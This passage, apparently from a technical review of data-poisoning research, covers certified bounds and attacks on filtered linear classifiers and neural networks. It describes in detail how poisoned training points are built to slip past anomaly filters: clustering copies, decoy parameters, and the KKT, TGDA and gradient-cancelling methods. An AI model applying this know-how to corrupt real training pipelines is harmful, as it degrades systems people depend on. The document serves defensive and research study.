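Steinhardt and colleagues had certified 7% and 10% with ten times as much poison. Most of the difference presumably comes from their oracle filter, which makes the feasible set much smaller. Suya and colleagues suspect that the best attack does less harm than their bounds allow, because the hinge loss can be well above the error rate.

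For the one-dimensional bell curves discussed earlier, they derive the exact error under the best possible attack. Let D be the distance between the class centres, σ the standard deviation of each class and Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The error without poison is Φ(−D/2σ). If the attacker cannot flip the sign of the weight, the best attack moves the threshold by some distance s, and the error becomes

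½Φ((2s − D)/2σ) + ½Φ((−2s − D)/2σ)

With D = 10 and 3% poison, the error rises from almost zero to 0.3% when σ is 1, from 0.6% to 1.2% when σ is 2, and from 15.9% to 16.0% when σ is 5. The error after poisoning is higher when the classes overlap more, but the increase is largest when σ is 2. When many points already lie on the wrong side of the threshold, moving it corrects almost as many errors as it causes. This may help explain why, on Adult, the ratios calculated from all the test data match the final error better than they match the increase.

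These increases are far smaller than the 32 points on Enron because the theorem fixes the weight at +1 or −1. A real support vector machine can shrink its weights, and training on extreme poisoned points favors smaller weights because the loss on those points grows with the size of the weights. If the weight falls from 1 to 0.1, classes whose average scores were 10 apart end up 1 apart. A small shift in the model's constant term can then misclassify many clean points. In simulations with an unrestricted weight, Suya and colleagues found that enlarging the feasible set shrank the weight and, once the set passed a certain size, raised the error.

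### Do these properties cause the vulnerability?

The table shows only a correlation across a few datasets, as Suya and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore changed MNIST-1-7 to see whether its vulnerability changed too. First they let poisoned images have pixel values up to 10 instead of 1, without changing the clean data or the model trained on it. Sep/Size fell from 0.23 to 0.02, and the damage from 3% poison grew from 2.4 to 15.6 percentage points. This is good evidence that the size of the feasible set matters, although nobody could submit such images in practice.

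They also replaced the images furthest from the decision boundary with copies of those closest to it. Sep/SD fell from 6.25 to 4.55 and the damage rose to 8.1 points. But Sep/Size fell as well, from 0.23 to 0.12, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of spread.

Filters offer another test because they shrink the feasible set without changing Sep or SD much. On Enron, the sphere and slab filters raised Sep/Size from 0.01 to 0.11, but 3% poison still increased the error by 25.6 points, compared with 31.9 without filters. Filtered Dogfish has almost the same Sep/Size, at 0.12, but its error rose by only 4.3 points. A smaller feasible set wasn't enough to protect Enron, whose classes overlapped heavily, with a Sep/SD of 1.18.

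Better features can improve both ratios. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using features from several image networks. The poison did less damage when the features came from a network that had trained longer, and each ratio had a correlation of −0.98 with the damage. When they left trucks and ships out of the networks' own training data, the correlations weakened to −0.66 for Sep/SD and −0.90 for Sep/Size. Both experiments assume that the attacker hasn't poisoned the network that produces the features.

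The ratios also depend on the choice of test points. The table uses only those that the clean-trained model classifies correctly. With all test points included, Adult's Sep/SD drops from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's, although Adult is far more robust. The ratios also don't predict how much error an attack will add.

Some datasets may also look robust only because the attacks are weak. Suya and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the best possible attack never does less damage when the attacker has more poison. On Enron, several of the attacks they tested did less damage as ε grew, so those attacks cannot have been optimal.

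### What a certificate can promise an operator

U* covers every possible attack of a given size, but only for the dataset used to compute it. A developer who tested a defence only on handwritten digits would have had no warning of the results on film reviews. Sep/SD and Sep/Size take very little computation, so a developer can use them to quickly check whether a benchmark resembles the intended task.

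The operator of a deployed system lacks the clean training set and the true class centres, but a small trusted sample can partly replace them. Suya and colleagues describe a filter that discards inputs whose features fall outside the range found in such a sample. Poison added later cannot shift this filter, so the argument for fixed filters applies. However, the operator still needs the loss on clean training data to compute U*.

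After training, step (ii) gives the operator a weaker guarantee that doesn't require clean data, since the total loss on the clean points cannot exceed the total loss on all points. If the average training loss is 0.05 and at most 3% poison got in, the average loss on the clean points is at most 0.0515, assuming the filter discarded no clean points.

This guarantee covers only the attack that has happened, but it can help an operator detect serious damage. In the attack on MNIST-1-7 with a data-fitted filter, the test loss rose from 0.03 to 0.69. If the loss on the clean training data rose by as much, the average loss over all the training data must have been at least 0.53. An operator who expected a value near 0.03 would have noticed a problem but not known which images caused it.

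The operator would have less warning if the attack raised the test loss much more than the training loss. Suya and colleagues found such a difference in error rates on Dogfish, without a filter:

| Poisoned fraction | Error on clean training images | Error on test images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 3.6% | 20.5% |
| 3% | 6.5% | 31.8% |

At 0.1%, the attacker added only about two images. Suya and colleagues attribute the difference to the small number of images and large number of features. The attacker had also seen the test images and could tailor the poison to them, so the error on new photographs may have been lower than the error in the last column.

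## Experiments: attacks on filtered linear classifiers

On both text datasets, the 2017 study left a wide gap between its upper bound and the best attack it found. In 2018, Koh and colleagues worked on improving the attacks. They limited the attacker to 3% poison and looked for attacks that would get past all five of the defender's filters. The basic min-max attack didn't get past all five, so they modified it.

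### The five filters

Each filter gives every training point an anomaly score and discards the 5% of each class with the highest scores. All five filters are fitted to the data, so the defender computes the scores from clean and poisoned points together.

| Filter | Points it removes |
|---|---|
| Sphere | far from the centre of their class |
| Slab | far from the centre of their class along the line between the two centres |
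| Loss | poorly fitted by a model trained on all the data |
| SVD (singular value decomposition) | far from the few directions that account for most of the data's size |
| Nearest-neighbour | far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |

The defender runs one filter at a time, and the attacker may not know which. Koh and colleagues therefore judge an attack by its result against whichever filter stops it best. Unless stated otherwise, the error rates below are the lowest across the five filters.

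The sphere and slab filters are stable because 3% poison can hardly move a class centre, so the attacker can compute the feasible set once from clean data and choose points inside it. The other three filters react strongly to a few points, so the attacker can change what they treat as normal.

### Why clustered poison looks normal

A nearest-neighbour filter is meant to catch isolated points. If the attacker submits 60 copies of one strange email, each copy has dozens of neighbours at distance zero and gets the lowest possible score. Clustering also helps against the other two sensitive filters. A large group of identical points adds a direction to the data, which the SVD filter is more likely to treat as normal. Fitting 60 identical emails also reduces the total training loss more than fitting a single odd one, so the copies are more likely to end up with a low loss.

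Concentrating the poison in a few places does not weaken the attack on two-class SVMs and logistic regression. By the two-point theorem of Koh and colleagues, described earlier, poison at one location per class can produce any θ the attacker can reach.

Under the hinge loss, a poisoned "spam" email pulls the weights in the direction of its own word counts if its margin is below 1, and doesn't pull at all if its margin is above 1. The average of all the emails that pull lies in the feasible set, which the theorem assumes is convex for each class. Its margin is the average of their margins, so it is also below 1. Replacing those emails with the same number of copies of their average leaves the total pull unchanged, so the same θ still minimises the training loss. An email with a margin of exactly 1 may pull with only part of its strength, which is why the theorem allows fractional copies.

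In logistic regression, the strength of the pull varies smoothly with the margin, and the proof needs more geometry. An SVM attack with k classes can require k(k − 1) distinct points, which is 90 for the ten digits.

The theorem also assumes a fixed filter, but a real filter changes when all the poison is moved to two places. Koh and colleagues argue that this change usually makes the poison look more normal. A defender could also discard exact duplicates, but the attacker can avoid this by adding a little random noise to each copy.

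### Keeping rounded emails inside the filter

Rounding can push a poisoned email out of the sphere, so in 2017 Steinhardt and colleagues kept their poisoned emails well inside it, which weakened the attack somewhat. Koh and colleagues instead limit the email's expected squared length after rounding.

A count x between 0 and 1 becomes 1 with probability x and 0 otherwise, so its expected square is x rather than x². For larger counts, the expected square lies on the straight line between the squares of the two nearest whole numbers. At 1.5, for example, it is 2.5, halfway between 1 and 4. Because the expected square is made of straight segments, the attacker can write the limit as a set of linear constraints.

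This removes the advantage of spreading an email thinly over many words, because ten words at 0.1 each now use up as much of the limit as one word at 1. The solutions therefore tend to contain mostly whole numbers, and rounding changes them less. The attacker also repeats each rounded email two or three times to keep the poison clustered.

### Why the basic attack fails with little poison

With 30% poison on the image datasets, the trained model fit the points that the basic min-max attack added. With 3% poison, the model can often do better by not fitting them, as in the one-dimensional example, where the clean loss stayed at zero.

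The test loss then stays low, and the loss filter can remove the poison. Five per cent of the combined Enron data is about 213 emails, and only 124 are poisoned, so the filter can remove much or all of the poison, depending on how the attacker divides it between the classes.

Koh and colleagues ran the basic attack on Enron with the improved rounding and the repeated emails. It raised test error to 10.0% against the loss filter, compared with 2.9% without poison. The attack was less effective without those two improvements.

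### Decoy parameters

To repair the attack, Koh and colleagues first choose the weights they want the defender to learn. These decoy parameters, θ_d, should have high test error but low loss on the clean training data. If their clean loss is high, the defender will find other weights that fit the combined data better, and 3% poison won't be enough to prevent that.

The attacker finds candidates as follows:

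1. Train a model θ_c on the clean data.
2. Select the test points on which θ_c has a loss above some threshold.
3. Flip their labels and add several copies of each to the clean training data.
4. Train on this enlarged set. The resulting weights are θ_d.

Training on flipped test points teaches the model to get those points wrong. Choosing points that θ_c already fits badly keeps the cost low, since their flipped versions tend to have a small loss under θ_c. By comparing θ_d with θ_c on the enlarged set, Koh and colleagues show that

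L_clean(θ_d) ≤ L_clean(θ_c) + (number of flipped copies / n) × (average loss of θ_c on the flipped copies)

For example, 400 flipped copies with an average loss of 0.5 can raise the clean loss on Enron by at most about 0.05. The paper describes the selection step inconsistently. Its account of the experiments applies the threshold to the loss after flipping, but its algorithm and this argument use the loss before flipping.

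Different thresholds and numbers of copies give different candidates. For Enron, Koh and colleagues generated 99 candidates and dropped any that had both a lower test error and a higher training loss than another. They ran the attack with each of the remaining 48 and kept the best result. For the much larger IMDB dataset, they used 18 candidates.

The improved min-max attack runs the same algorithm as before with one extra constraint on every poisoned point:

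ℓ(θ_d; x, y) ≤ τ

In the experiments τ was 0.25, and the results didn't depend much on this choice. The attacker now looks for points that the current model gets badly wrong and the decoy gets right. Training on them moves the weights towards the decoy. If the defender learns weights close to θ_d, the poison has a low loss and the loss filter doesn't remove it.

The defender has a reason to switch from the clean-trained model to the decoy θ_d when the decoy has a lower loss on the combined data. Ignoring the penalty on large weights, 3% poison adds at most 0.03 × 0.25 = 0.0075 to the decoy's combined loss. If the decoy's clean loss is 0.1 higher than the clean-trained model's, switching lowers the combined loss only if the poison's average loss under the clean-trained weights is above about 3.6. If the decoy's clean loss is only 0.02 higher, the threshold falls to about 0.9. The defender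 may settle on weights between the two models, but the lower the decoy's clean loss, the easier it is to reach.

The extra constraint can only reduce the combined training loss that the attacker can force, so the improved attack is a worse solution to the min-max problem, even though it is more effective as an attack. It can't replace the basic version for computing certificates, because its upper bound would cover only attackers who satisfy the decoy constraint. Koh and colleagues leave open whether decoy parameters could help tighten the certificates.

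### Results of the improved attack

With 3% poison, the improved attack raised test error from 2.9% to 23.7% on Enron and from 11.9% to 29.2% on IMDB. The same attack without decoy parameters reached a test error of 10.0% on Enron, against the same filters and the same training by the defender.

On all ten MNIST digits, the attack raised the error from 7.5% to 13.7% against the loss filter and to 15.2% against the sphere filter.

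The 2017 certificates had shown that the image tasks MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish are hard to attack with this little poison, so Koh and colleagues ran the improved attack only on Enron, IMDB and all ten MNIST digits. The attack described next uses the test loss directly. With 3% poison, it raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 8% but barely affected MNIST-1-7.

### Two attacks that use the test loss

Koh and colleagues built two other attacks for comparison. Neither relies on the training loss as a stand-in.

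The influence attack is the improved gradient attack described in the first section, which moves only one poisoned point per class. The older version, which moved every poisoned point separately and used plain rounding, never raised the error on Enron above about 10%.

The KKT attack takes its name from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which describe the solution of a constrained optimisation problem. It uses the test set to find decoy parameters and then looks for poison that makes the defender learn them. For the defender to stop at θ_d, the slope of the training loss there has to be zero. With one poisoned point per class, x₊ and x₋, this means

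g + λθ_d − ε₊x₊ + ε₋x₋ = 0

Here g is the gradient of the clean training loss at θ_d, and ε₊ and ε₋ are the numbers of poisoned points with each label, divided by n. Both points must have a margin of at most 1 under θ_d, or they wouldn't affect the weights. The attacker minimizes the norm of the left-hand side. For a fixed split between the labels, this is a convex problem that can be solved without training a model at each step, so the attacker can quickly try seven splits for every decoy.

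| Attack, 3% poison | Enron error | Time to reach 17% on Enron | IMDB error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 286 minutes | too slow to run |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27 seconds | 27.8% |
| Improved min-max | 23.7% | 28 minutes | 29.2% |

The influence attack was the slowest, although it also had a graphics processor. The min-max attack took 28 minutes to process its first decoy, but that decoy already gave an error of 23.0%.

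The influence attack maximises the test loss directly, but it probably came last because it can stop at a local maximum and has no way to aim for a low loss on the poison. It relies on clustering to get past the loss filter, and rounding sometimes makes this fail. If a word count of 0.01 happens to be rounded to 1 and the word has a large weight, the email's loss jumps and the filter removes it. The attack gains a few points on Enron if it keeps updating its estimate of the filter, but it is no faster.

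The KKT and min-max attacks are close enough in strength that random rounding could account for some of the difference. Both depend on good decoys, but the attacker doesn't have to reach a decoy exactly. Koh and colleagues found that aiming for an unreachable decoy with very high test error sometimes did more harm than reaching one with modest test error. The KKT attack also suits targeted poisoning, since the decoy can encode any goal. Its weakness is that it has to search over ways to split the poisoned points between labels, which becomes infeasible with ten classes.

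In the influence experiments, removing the nearest-neighbour and SVD filters would have made no difference. The sphere filter was essential because it stops points from lying arbitrarily far away. The slab filter mattered most on the image datasets. Without it, 1% poison raised the error to 4% on MNIST-1-7 and 8% on Dogfish.

### Choosing the poison one point at a time

The KKT attack tries to reach the decoy in one step, with a number of poisoned points fixed in advance. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, approach a chosen target model gradually. In each round, the attacker trains a model θ_t on the clean data and the poison so far, and then adds the point with the largest value of

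ℓ(θ_t; x, y) − ℓ(θ_target; x, y)

This attack resembles the improved min-max attack in that both look for points that the current model gets wrong and the target gets right. The min-max attack only requires the loss under the target to stay below τ, while this attack subtracts that loss from the loss under the current model.

As the number of poisoned points T grows, the trained model behaves more like the target. Suya and colleagues prove that, for a convex loss with suitable regularisation, the largest difference in loss between the two models on any input shrinks roughly as log(T)/T. This difference shrinks sooner if the target has a low loss on the clean data, which supports the way Koh, Steinhardt and Liang choose decoys.

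They also prove a lower bound on the number of poisoned points. Leave out regularisation and take any alternative model θ. The defender will learn the target only if its total training loss is no higher than that of θ. On the clean data alone, the target may start behind, and each poisoned point can make up only a limited amount. The attacker therefore needs at least

n × (L_clean(θ_target) − L_clean(θ)) / max over (x, y) of (ℓ(θ; x, y) − ℓ(θ_target; x, y))

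points. If the target's total clean loss is 100 higher than that of θ, and no possible input closes the gap by more than 5, the attacker needs at least 20. The models that turn up during the attack are natural choices for θ, so the attacker can compute this bound along the way.

The table gives results without any filter. In each row, both attacks use the same target and the same number of poisoned points.

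| Model and dataset | Error of the target | Poisoned points (share of clean data) | Lower bound on points | Error after the new attack | Error after the KKT attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, MNIST-1-7 | 6.0% | 1,737 (13%) | 874 | 5.4% | 5.7% |
| SVM, MNIST-1-7 | 16.7% | 6,192 (48%) | 4,904 | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| SVM, Dogfish | 10.7% | 32 (1.8%) | 15 | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| SVM, Dogfish | 32.8% | 169 (9.4%) | 83 | 28.3% | 28.2% |
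| Logistic regression, MNIST-1-7 | 15.5% | 3,907 (30%) | – | 12.9% | 2.9% |
| Logistic regression, Dogfish | 32.7% | 181 (10%) | – | 27.5% | 0.5% |

The two attacks did similar damage to SVMs. On logistic regression the KKT attack nearly failed, and on Dogfish it left the classifier more accurate than clean training did. Suya and colleagues explain that the KKT attack's optimisation problem is not convex with the logistic loss. Their own search for the best point is also non-convex with that loss, but it is easier to solve. They couldn't compute a valid lower bound for logistic regression, because the bound requires the exact maximum.

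The lower bounds are consistent with the earlier evidence that MNIST-1-7 is much harder to poison than Dogfish. However, each bound applies only to the model that the attack produced. Another model with the same error rate might require fewer poisoning points, so the bounds do not certify how hard the dataset is to poison. Suya and colleagues leave defences to future work. A filter would restrict the search for the best point and should raise the number of points needed.

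### Random label errors as a baseline

An attacker who skips the optimisation can simply give training examples wrong labels. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tested this on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which has small pictures of clothing in the same format. They trained each model on 8,000 images, after replacing a random share of the labels with random wrong ones, and tested it on 2,000. The table gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points:

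| Labels changed | MNIST, logistic regression | MNIST, SVM | Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | Fashion-MNIST, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| 10% | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 6.6 |
| 20% | 7.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

Random forests, which combine many decision trees, lost less than 1 point in every case. Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed, and with 2,000 test images a difference of a point or so may be due to chance. That could explain why the SVM on Fashion-MNIST did slightly better with 20% wrong labels than with 10%.

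On the ten MNIST digits, the improved min-max attack caused an increase of 6.2 points with 3% poison, about as much as changing 20% of the labels at random. The comparison is rough because changing a label also removes a clean example, which adding a point does not, and because the training sets differ in size. The min-max attack also had to get past a filter, and the random label changes did not.

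Koh and colleagues also tried an attack that picks the most damaging test examples, flips their labels and adds them to the training set. Even with the examples chosen this way, the attack was much weaker than their others. They conclude that an attacker who faces filters seems to need control over the features as well as the labels.

### What the attacker has to know

The attacks still work without the test set but do less damage. When the attacker uses the clean training data instead, the Enron error falls from 23.7% to 19.0% for the improved min-max attack, from about 22.5% to 16.5% for the KKT attack and from 18.3% to 10.9% for the influence attack. So part of the damage was specific to the known test emails, especially for the influence attack, which optimised the test loss directly. Using the training loss as a stand-in weakens the min-max attack only a little here and makes it less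 dependent on one particular test set.

The attacker may also guess wrong about the defender's training. Koh and colleagues tested attacks built for the hinge loss on a defender who used the logistic loss, and attacks built for full training on a defender who went through the data only once. All three attacks stayed effective against four of the filters, but the loss filter greatly reduced the damage in both cases. An attacker who expects to be wrong about the model can lower τ, so that the poison keeps a low loss even if the defender's model differs somewhat from the decoy.

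### Does regularisation help the defender?

The theory relies on regularisation to limit the gap between training and test loss, and raising λ tenfold shrinks the bound on that gap by a factor of about 3.2. Strong regularisation also limits how far any single email can move the weights, so it looks like a natural defence.

Koh and colleagues used Enron to test how poison built for one regularisation strength, λ, performs when the defender uses another. They built the poison for λ = 0.09, then varied the defender's λ from 0.009 to 0.9 without changing the poison. Against the sphere filter, stronger regularisation generally increased test error. That filter doesn't depend on the trained weights, so the same poison passed it each time and the differences in error came from training alone. At λ = 0.009, test error was below 10% under the influence attack but still 22% under the min-max attack.

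Their explanation is that a strongly regularised model is less able to fit the poison and the clean data together. Suppose the poisoned "spam" consists of common office words plus a few rare ones. A flexible model can put large weights on the rare words and classify ordinary office mail almost as before. If regularisation penalises large weights too heavily, the model has to change the weights of the office words instead, and it then misclassifies legitimate mail.

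The loss filter complicates this because changing λ changes the trained weights, which may give some of the poison a high enough loss to be filtered out. Stronger regularisation therefore sometimes helped the defender. But as λ rose above 0.09, the min-max attack at first did more harm against this filter, perhaps because its fixed threshold τ left a wider safety margin than the KKT attack had.

Koh and colleagues take these results as a sign that the attacks do not exploit overfitting, since attacks that did would have done more damage under weak regularisation. This is reasonable for Enron, but the poison was built for only one value of λ, and an attacker who knew that the defender used λ = 0.009 might have found a more damaging attack. The conclusion also doesn't hold for every dataset, since the attacks that Suya, Zhang and colleagues ran on unfiltered Dogfish in 2023 did benefit from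 overfitting.

The theory and the Enron experiment are compatible, because regularisation shrinks the gap but also raises the training loss an attacker can force. On Enron, the higher training loss seems to have mattered more.

Other researchers found that regularisation does protect against poisoning. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020) criticises earlier work for holding λ constant regardless of the attack's strength, and reports that a squared penalty on the weights makes the trained model more stable. *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021) reaches the same conclusion for logistic regression and argues that a constant λ makes learning algorithms look less robust than they are. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) extends the result to neural networks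 and to a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, though the squared penalty was usually more stable.

The disagreement comes largely from how the defender chooses λ. Koh and colleagues have the defender choose λ using clean data before the attack, then vary it without regard to the damage. In the newer work, the defender chooses λ after the data is poisoned, using a small trusted dataset in the 2023 experiments. The attacker anticipates this choice, so Carnerero-Cano and colleagues still measure a worst case.

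A defender who tries several values of λ, including the original, and keeps the one with the lowest loss on trusted data can't do worse on that data than with the original. The chosen penalty may be stronger or weaker. On Enron, a defender using a sphere filter against the influence attack would presumably have chosen a weaker one. The evidence therefore supports tuning λ on trusted data more clearly than it supports strong regularisation.

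Koh and colleagues always apply a filter and design the poison to pass it, while *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* leaves combining regularisation with other defences to future work. None of these studies tests a tuned λ against the improved min-max attack with a filter in place.

Without trusted data, the defender has to tune λ on the poisoned set, so the attacker can target the choice of λ as well. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* also found that poison can strongly affect which value the defender selects.

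### Better filters and trusted data

Koh and colleagues doubt that a filter with a better model of what real emails or images look like would stop these attacks. For many ordinary distributions, including the multivariate normal, an attacker can shift the averages considerably with points that even a perfect model of the data would accept. Researchers can also change photographs imperceptibly so that an image classifier gets them badly wrong. The min-max attacker could probably use the same technique to find realistic-looking images with a high loss.

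Extra information may help the defender more. If the defender knows when each training example arrived, a short burst of unusual examples stands out. With a trusted dataset, the defender can test each new example separately. A 2008 defence called Reject on Negative Impact trains one model on the trusted data alone and another with the new example added, and rejects the example if the two models differ too much.

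A defender with plenty of trusted data can train on it alone. If the defender has only a little, a strict filter may reject unusual but legitimate examples, while a lenient one may admit poisoned ones. Koh and colleagues consider it an open question whether a small trusted set can defeat attackers without a large loss of accuracy.

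## Experiments: neural networks

A linear model usually can't fit every training point, so an attacker can force its training loss up. A neural network with enough weights can often fit every point, including the poisoned ones, with almost zero loss. This interpolation removes most of the signal that a min-max attacker uses.

### What interpolation does to the min-max objective

If a network can fit the clean images together with almost any set of poisoned images, the lowest achievable combined loss is almost always close to zero, so it gives the attacker little basis for choosing one set over another.

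The slope of the loss nearly disappears as well. Image networks usually minimise the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to an image's training label. If the trained network gives a poisoned image's label a probability of 0.9999, the loss is about 0.0001. Its slope with respect to the image shrinks by a similar factor, so gradient ascent barely changes the image.

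Test error can rise even when training loss stays near zero. Suppose the attacker adds 50 photographs of dogs labelled "cat". A flexible network can learn these labels and still classify every dog in the clean training set correctly, because its decision boundary can separate the two groups. New dogs that resemble the 50 may then be classified as cats.

Even a very large network cannot fit contradictory labels on identical images. With the 60,000 MNIST training images and 3% poison, for example, an attacker can copy 200 of the images nine times each and give the copies the nine wrong labels. The network minimises its loss on these images by giving every digit a probability of 10%, which leaves a total loss of 10 × log 10, or about 23, for each original and its copies. The combined loss then can't fall below about 0.077. An attacker who maximises training loss has a reason to prefer attacks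 like this one, although it contradicts only 0.3% of the clean images and would probably do little harm to predictions on new images.

Strong regularisation and early stopping (ending training before the network has fitted all the data) can also prevent interpolation. The combined loss then stays above zero, which gives the attacker a gradient to follow. But as with linear models, following that gradient may produce poison that the network never fits.

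### Separate objectives for attacker and defender

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, gave up the shared loss. They treat poisoning as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The attacker leads by choosing the poison P, and the defender follows by training on the combined data:

maximise over P: L_val(θ̂(P))

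where: θ̂(P) = the θ that minimises L_all(θ)

L_val is the loss on a validation set of clean images that the attacker holds back. Using L_val gives the bilevel problem from the first section, with the validation set in place of the test set. The min-max problem is the special case in which both players use L_all.

To solve the game, Lu and colleagues use total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), which alternates between two updates:

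P ← P − α · (∂²L_all/∂P∂θ) · H⁻¹ · (∂L_val/∂θ)

θ ← θ − β · ∂L_all/∂θ

Here α and β are step sizes and H is the Hessian of the combined training loss. The first update uses the same chain rule as the 2012 attack on SVMs. The second is an ordinary training step, so the attacker never has to fully retrain the network during the attack. The attacker also never writes out H. Conjugate gradient, an iterative method, finds the product of H⁻¹ with a vector from products of H with vectors, which take little computation.

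Earlier attacks adjusted poisoned points one at a time. In this attack, a second neural network takes clean images and their labels and produces poisoned images, which keep their correct labels. The first update changes the weights of this second network, so the running time doesn't grow with the number of poisoned points. Before the attack, the second network learns to reproduce its input, so the poison starts out looking like ordinary images. Without this step, the damage to a convolutional network fell from 1.11 to 0.41 percentage points.

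### Held-out loss against training loss

Lu and colleagues compared five attacks on the ten MNIST digits with 3% poison and no filter. The three models were logistic regression, a three-layer network and a convolutional network, which scans an image for local patterns. The table gives the drop in test accuracy in percentage points, after full retraining on the poisoned data:

| Attack | Loss that guides the attacker | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network | Hours for the convolutional network |
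|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | none | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Basic min-max | training | 2.55 | −0.03 | −0.42 | 63 |
| Improved min-max | training, with decoy parameters | 2.79 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 246 |
| Back-gradient (2017) | held-out | 2.53 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 2,153 |
| TGDA | held-out | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 | 75 |

The negative numbers mean that the poisoned networks were slightly more accurate than the clean ones. The min-max attacks did about as well as the others on logistic regression, which cannot fit all of MNIST, but had almost no effect on the networks.

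Interpolation would produce this pattern, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. Lu and colleagues instead point to the lack of convexity and to a problem that linear models share: the clean loss can stay low while the combined loss rises. They don't report how well the poisoned networks fitted their training data. The choice of loss can't be the only obstacle, because the back-gradient attack uses held-out loss and also did little harm to the networks.

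A closer comparison keeps TGDA and changes only the attacker's loss. Replacing the validation loss with the combined training loss reduced the drop on logistic regression from 2.79 points to 0.02. For the two networks, the paper gives the same figures as for the basic min-max attack, so these may not be separate measurements. The basic min-max attack maximises the same training loss but still causes a drop of 2.55 points on logistic regression. One likely reason is that it can choose wrong labels, while TGDA can change only the images.

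Decoy parameters don't make training loss a workable stand-in for test loss on neural networks. Decoys usually come from training on many flipped labels, which barely lower a network's accuracy. When Lu and colleagues added one wrongly labelled image for every clean one, accuracy fell by only 0.1 points on the three-layer network and 0.07 on the convolutional one.

TGDA did more damage on CIFAR-10. With 3% poison, the accuracy of a small convolutional network fell from 69.4% to 65.2%, and that of ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer image network, fell from 95.0% to 89.4%. Wrong labels lowered the same two networks' accuracy by 0.45 and 0.16 percentage points. To attack ResNet-18, Lu and colleagues had to split the data into eight parts and run them on eight graphics processors, which took 162 hours.

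The damage to the convolutional network also depended on the order of play, falling from 1.11 to 0.47 points when the defender moved first. For an SVM with a fixed filter, the 2017 guarantee depends on the two orders giving nearly the same value. That argument requires a convex loss and a shared objective, and this game has neither.

Some earlier attacks had looked stronger because researchers tested them on small training sets. When Lu and colleagues enlarged the training set for two older attacks while keeping the poisoned fraction at 3%, both became less effective. Results from 1,000 training images are therefore weak evidence of how well an attack will work on 60,000.

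An attacker who doesn't know the defender's model has to build the poison against a substitute. Poison built against logistic regression lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.27 points. Poison built against the convolutional network lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 3.22 points, more than poison built against logistic regression itself did. TGDA had therefore not found the best attack on logistic regression, even though it is the simplest of the three models.

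### Choosing the weights first

An attack that lowers a network's accuracy by one or two points could be weak because the optimisation is poor or because 3% poison can't do much more. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried to distinguish these explanations. They began with gradient-based parameter corruption, in which the attacker overwrites the weights directly instead of poisoning the data. When the change was about as large as the trained weights, it reduced accuracy on MNIST by 67 to 86 points. The TGDA poison had moved the weights of logistic regression more than twice as far but reduced accuracy by only 2.79 points. The distance the weights moved was clearly not the limit, so the next step was to find out whether poison could push them in the harmful direction.

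Their attack, gradient cancelling, refines the KKT attack described in the previous section. The attacker first obtains harmful weights θ_t by parameter corruption and then looks for poison that makes training stop there, by minimising

½ ‖g_clean + ε · g_poison‖²

where g_clean and g_poison are the average gradients of the loss on the clean and poisoned points, both computed at θ_t. Parameter corruption supplies more harmful targets than label flipping did, and the method isn't restricted to linear models. Held-out images help the attacker pick a target, but the poison itself comes from gradients on the training data.

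### The reachability threshold

Some targets cannot be reached. For binary logistic regression, Lu and colleagues derive the smallest poisoned fraction that could produce a given θ_t. As all the weights grow in proportion, the loss on a point with margin m under θ_t changes at a rate of −m/(1 + eᵐ). This rate is positive and has no upper limit for misclassified points. For correctly classified points it is negative, with a minimum of about −0.278 at a margin of about 1.28.

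Write s for the average of this quantity over the clean points. Training can stop at θ_t only if the clean and poisoned contributions cancel. When s is positive, the clean data pull the weights towards zero and the poison has to hold them out. Each poisoned point can contribute at most 0.278 to this, so the attacker needs

ε ≥ τ = s/0.278

If ε is below τ, no poison can produce θ_t. When s is negative, any ε above zero is enough in principle, because a poisoned point can have as much influence as needed if it is far enough away.

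The threshold limits which weights an attacker can reach, but a target with a lower threshold can do just as much damage. In the one-dimensional example with the hinge loss, a poisoned point can contribute at most 1, so τ equals s. The target θ = −0.5 misclassifies every clean point and has a threshold of 0.5. The target θ = −0.1 misclassifies the same points, but its threshold is only 0.1, because s shrinks with the weight. To reach it with 10% poison, the attacker must place the poison at yx = −10, which the filter in that example rejects. If feature size were unlimited, the attacker could choose targets closer and closer to zero and cause the same errors with less and less poison.

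Lu and colleagues found the same effect on MNIST. Halving the target weights for logistic regression leaves its decisions unchanged but lowers the threshold from 1.15 to 0.54. With 3% poison, accuracy then fell by 44 points instead of 23.

For more than two classes, Lu and colleagues prove a weaker condition. With ten classes, its threshold is about a quarter of the binary formula's. For networks, the condition comes from the last layer alone, so a target above the threshold may still be unreachable. The table uses the binary formula because they found it predicts their results better, but its thresholds are estimates, not proven limits. TinyImageNet has 100,000 small training photographs in 200 classes, and ResNet-34 is a deeper relative of ResNet-18. The last four columns give the accuracy drop in percentage points. At 100%, there are as many poisoned images as clean ones.

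| Model and dataset | Drop at the target weights | Threshold | Cancelling, 3% | Cancelling, 100% | TGDA, 3% | TGDA, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 70.9 | 115% | 23.0 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 9.0 |
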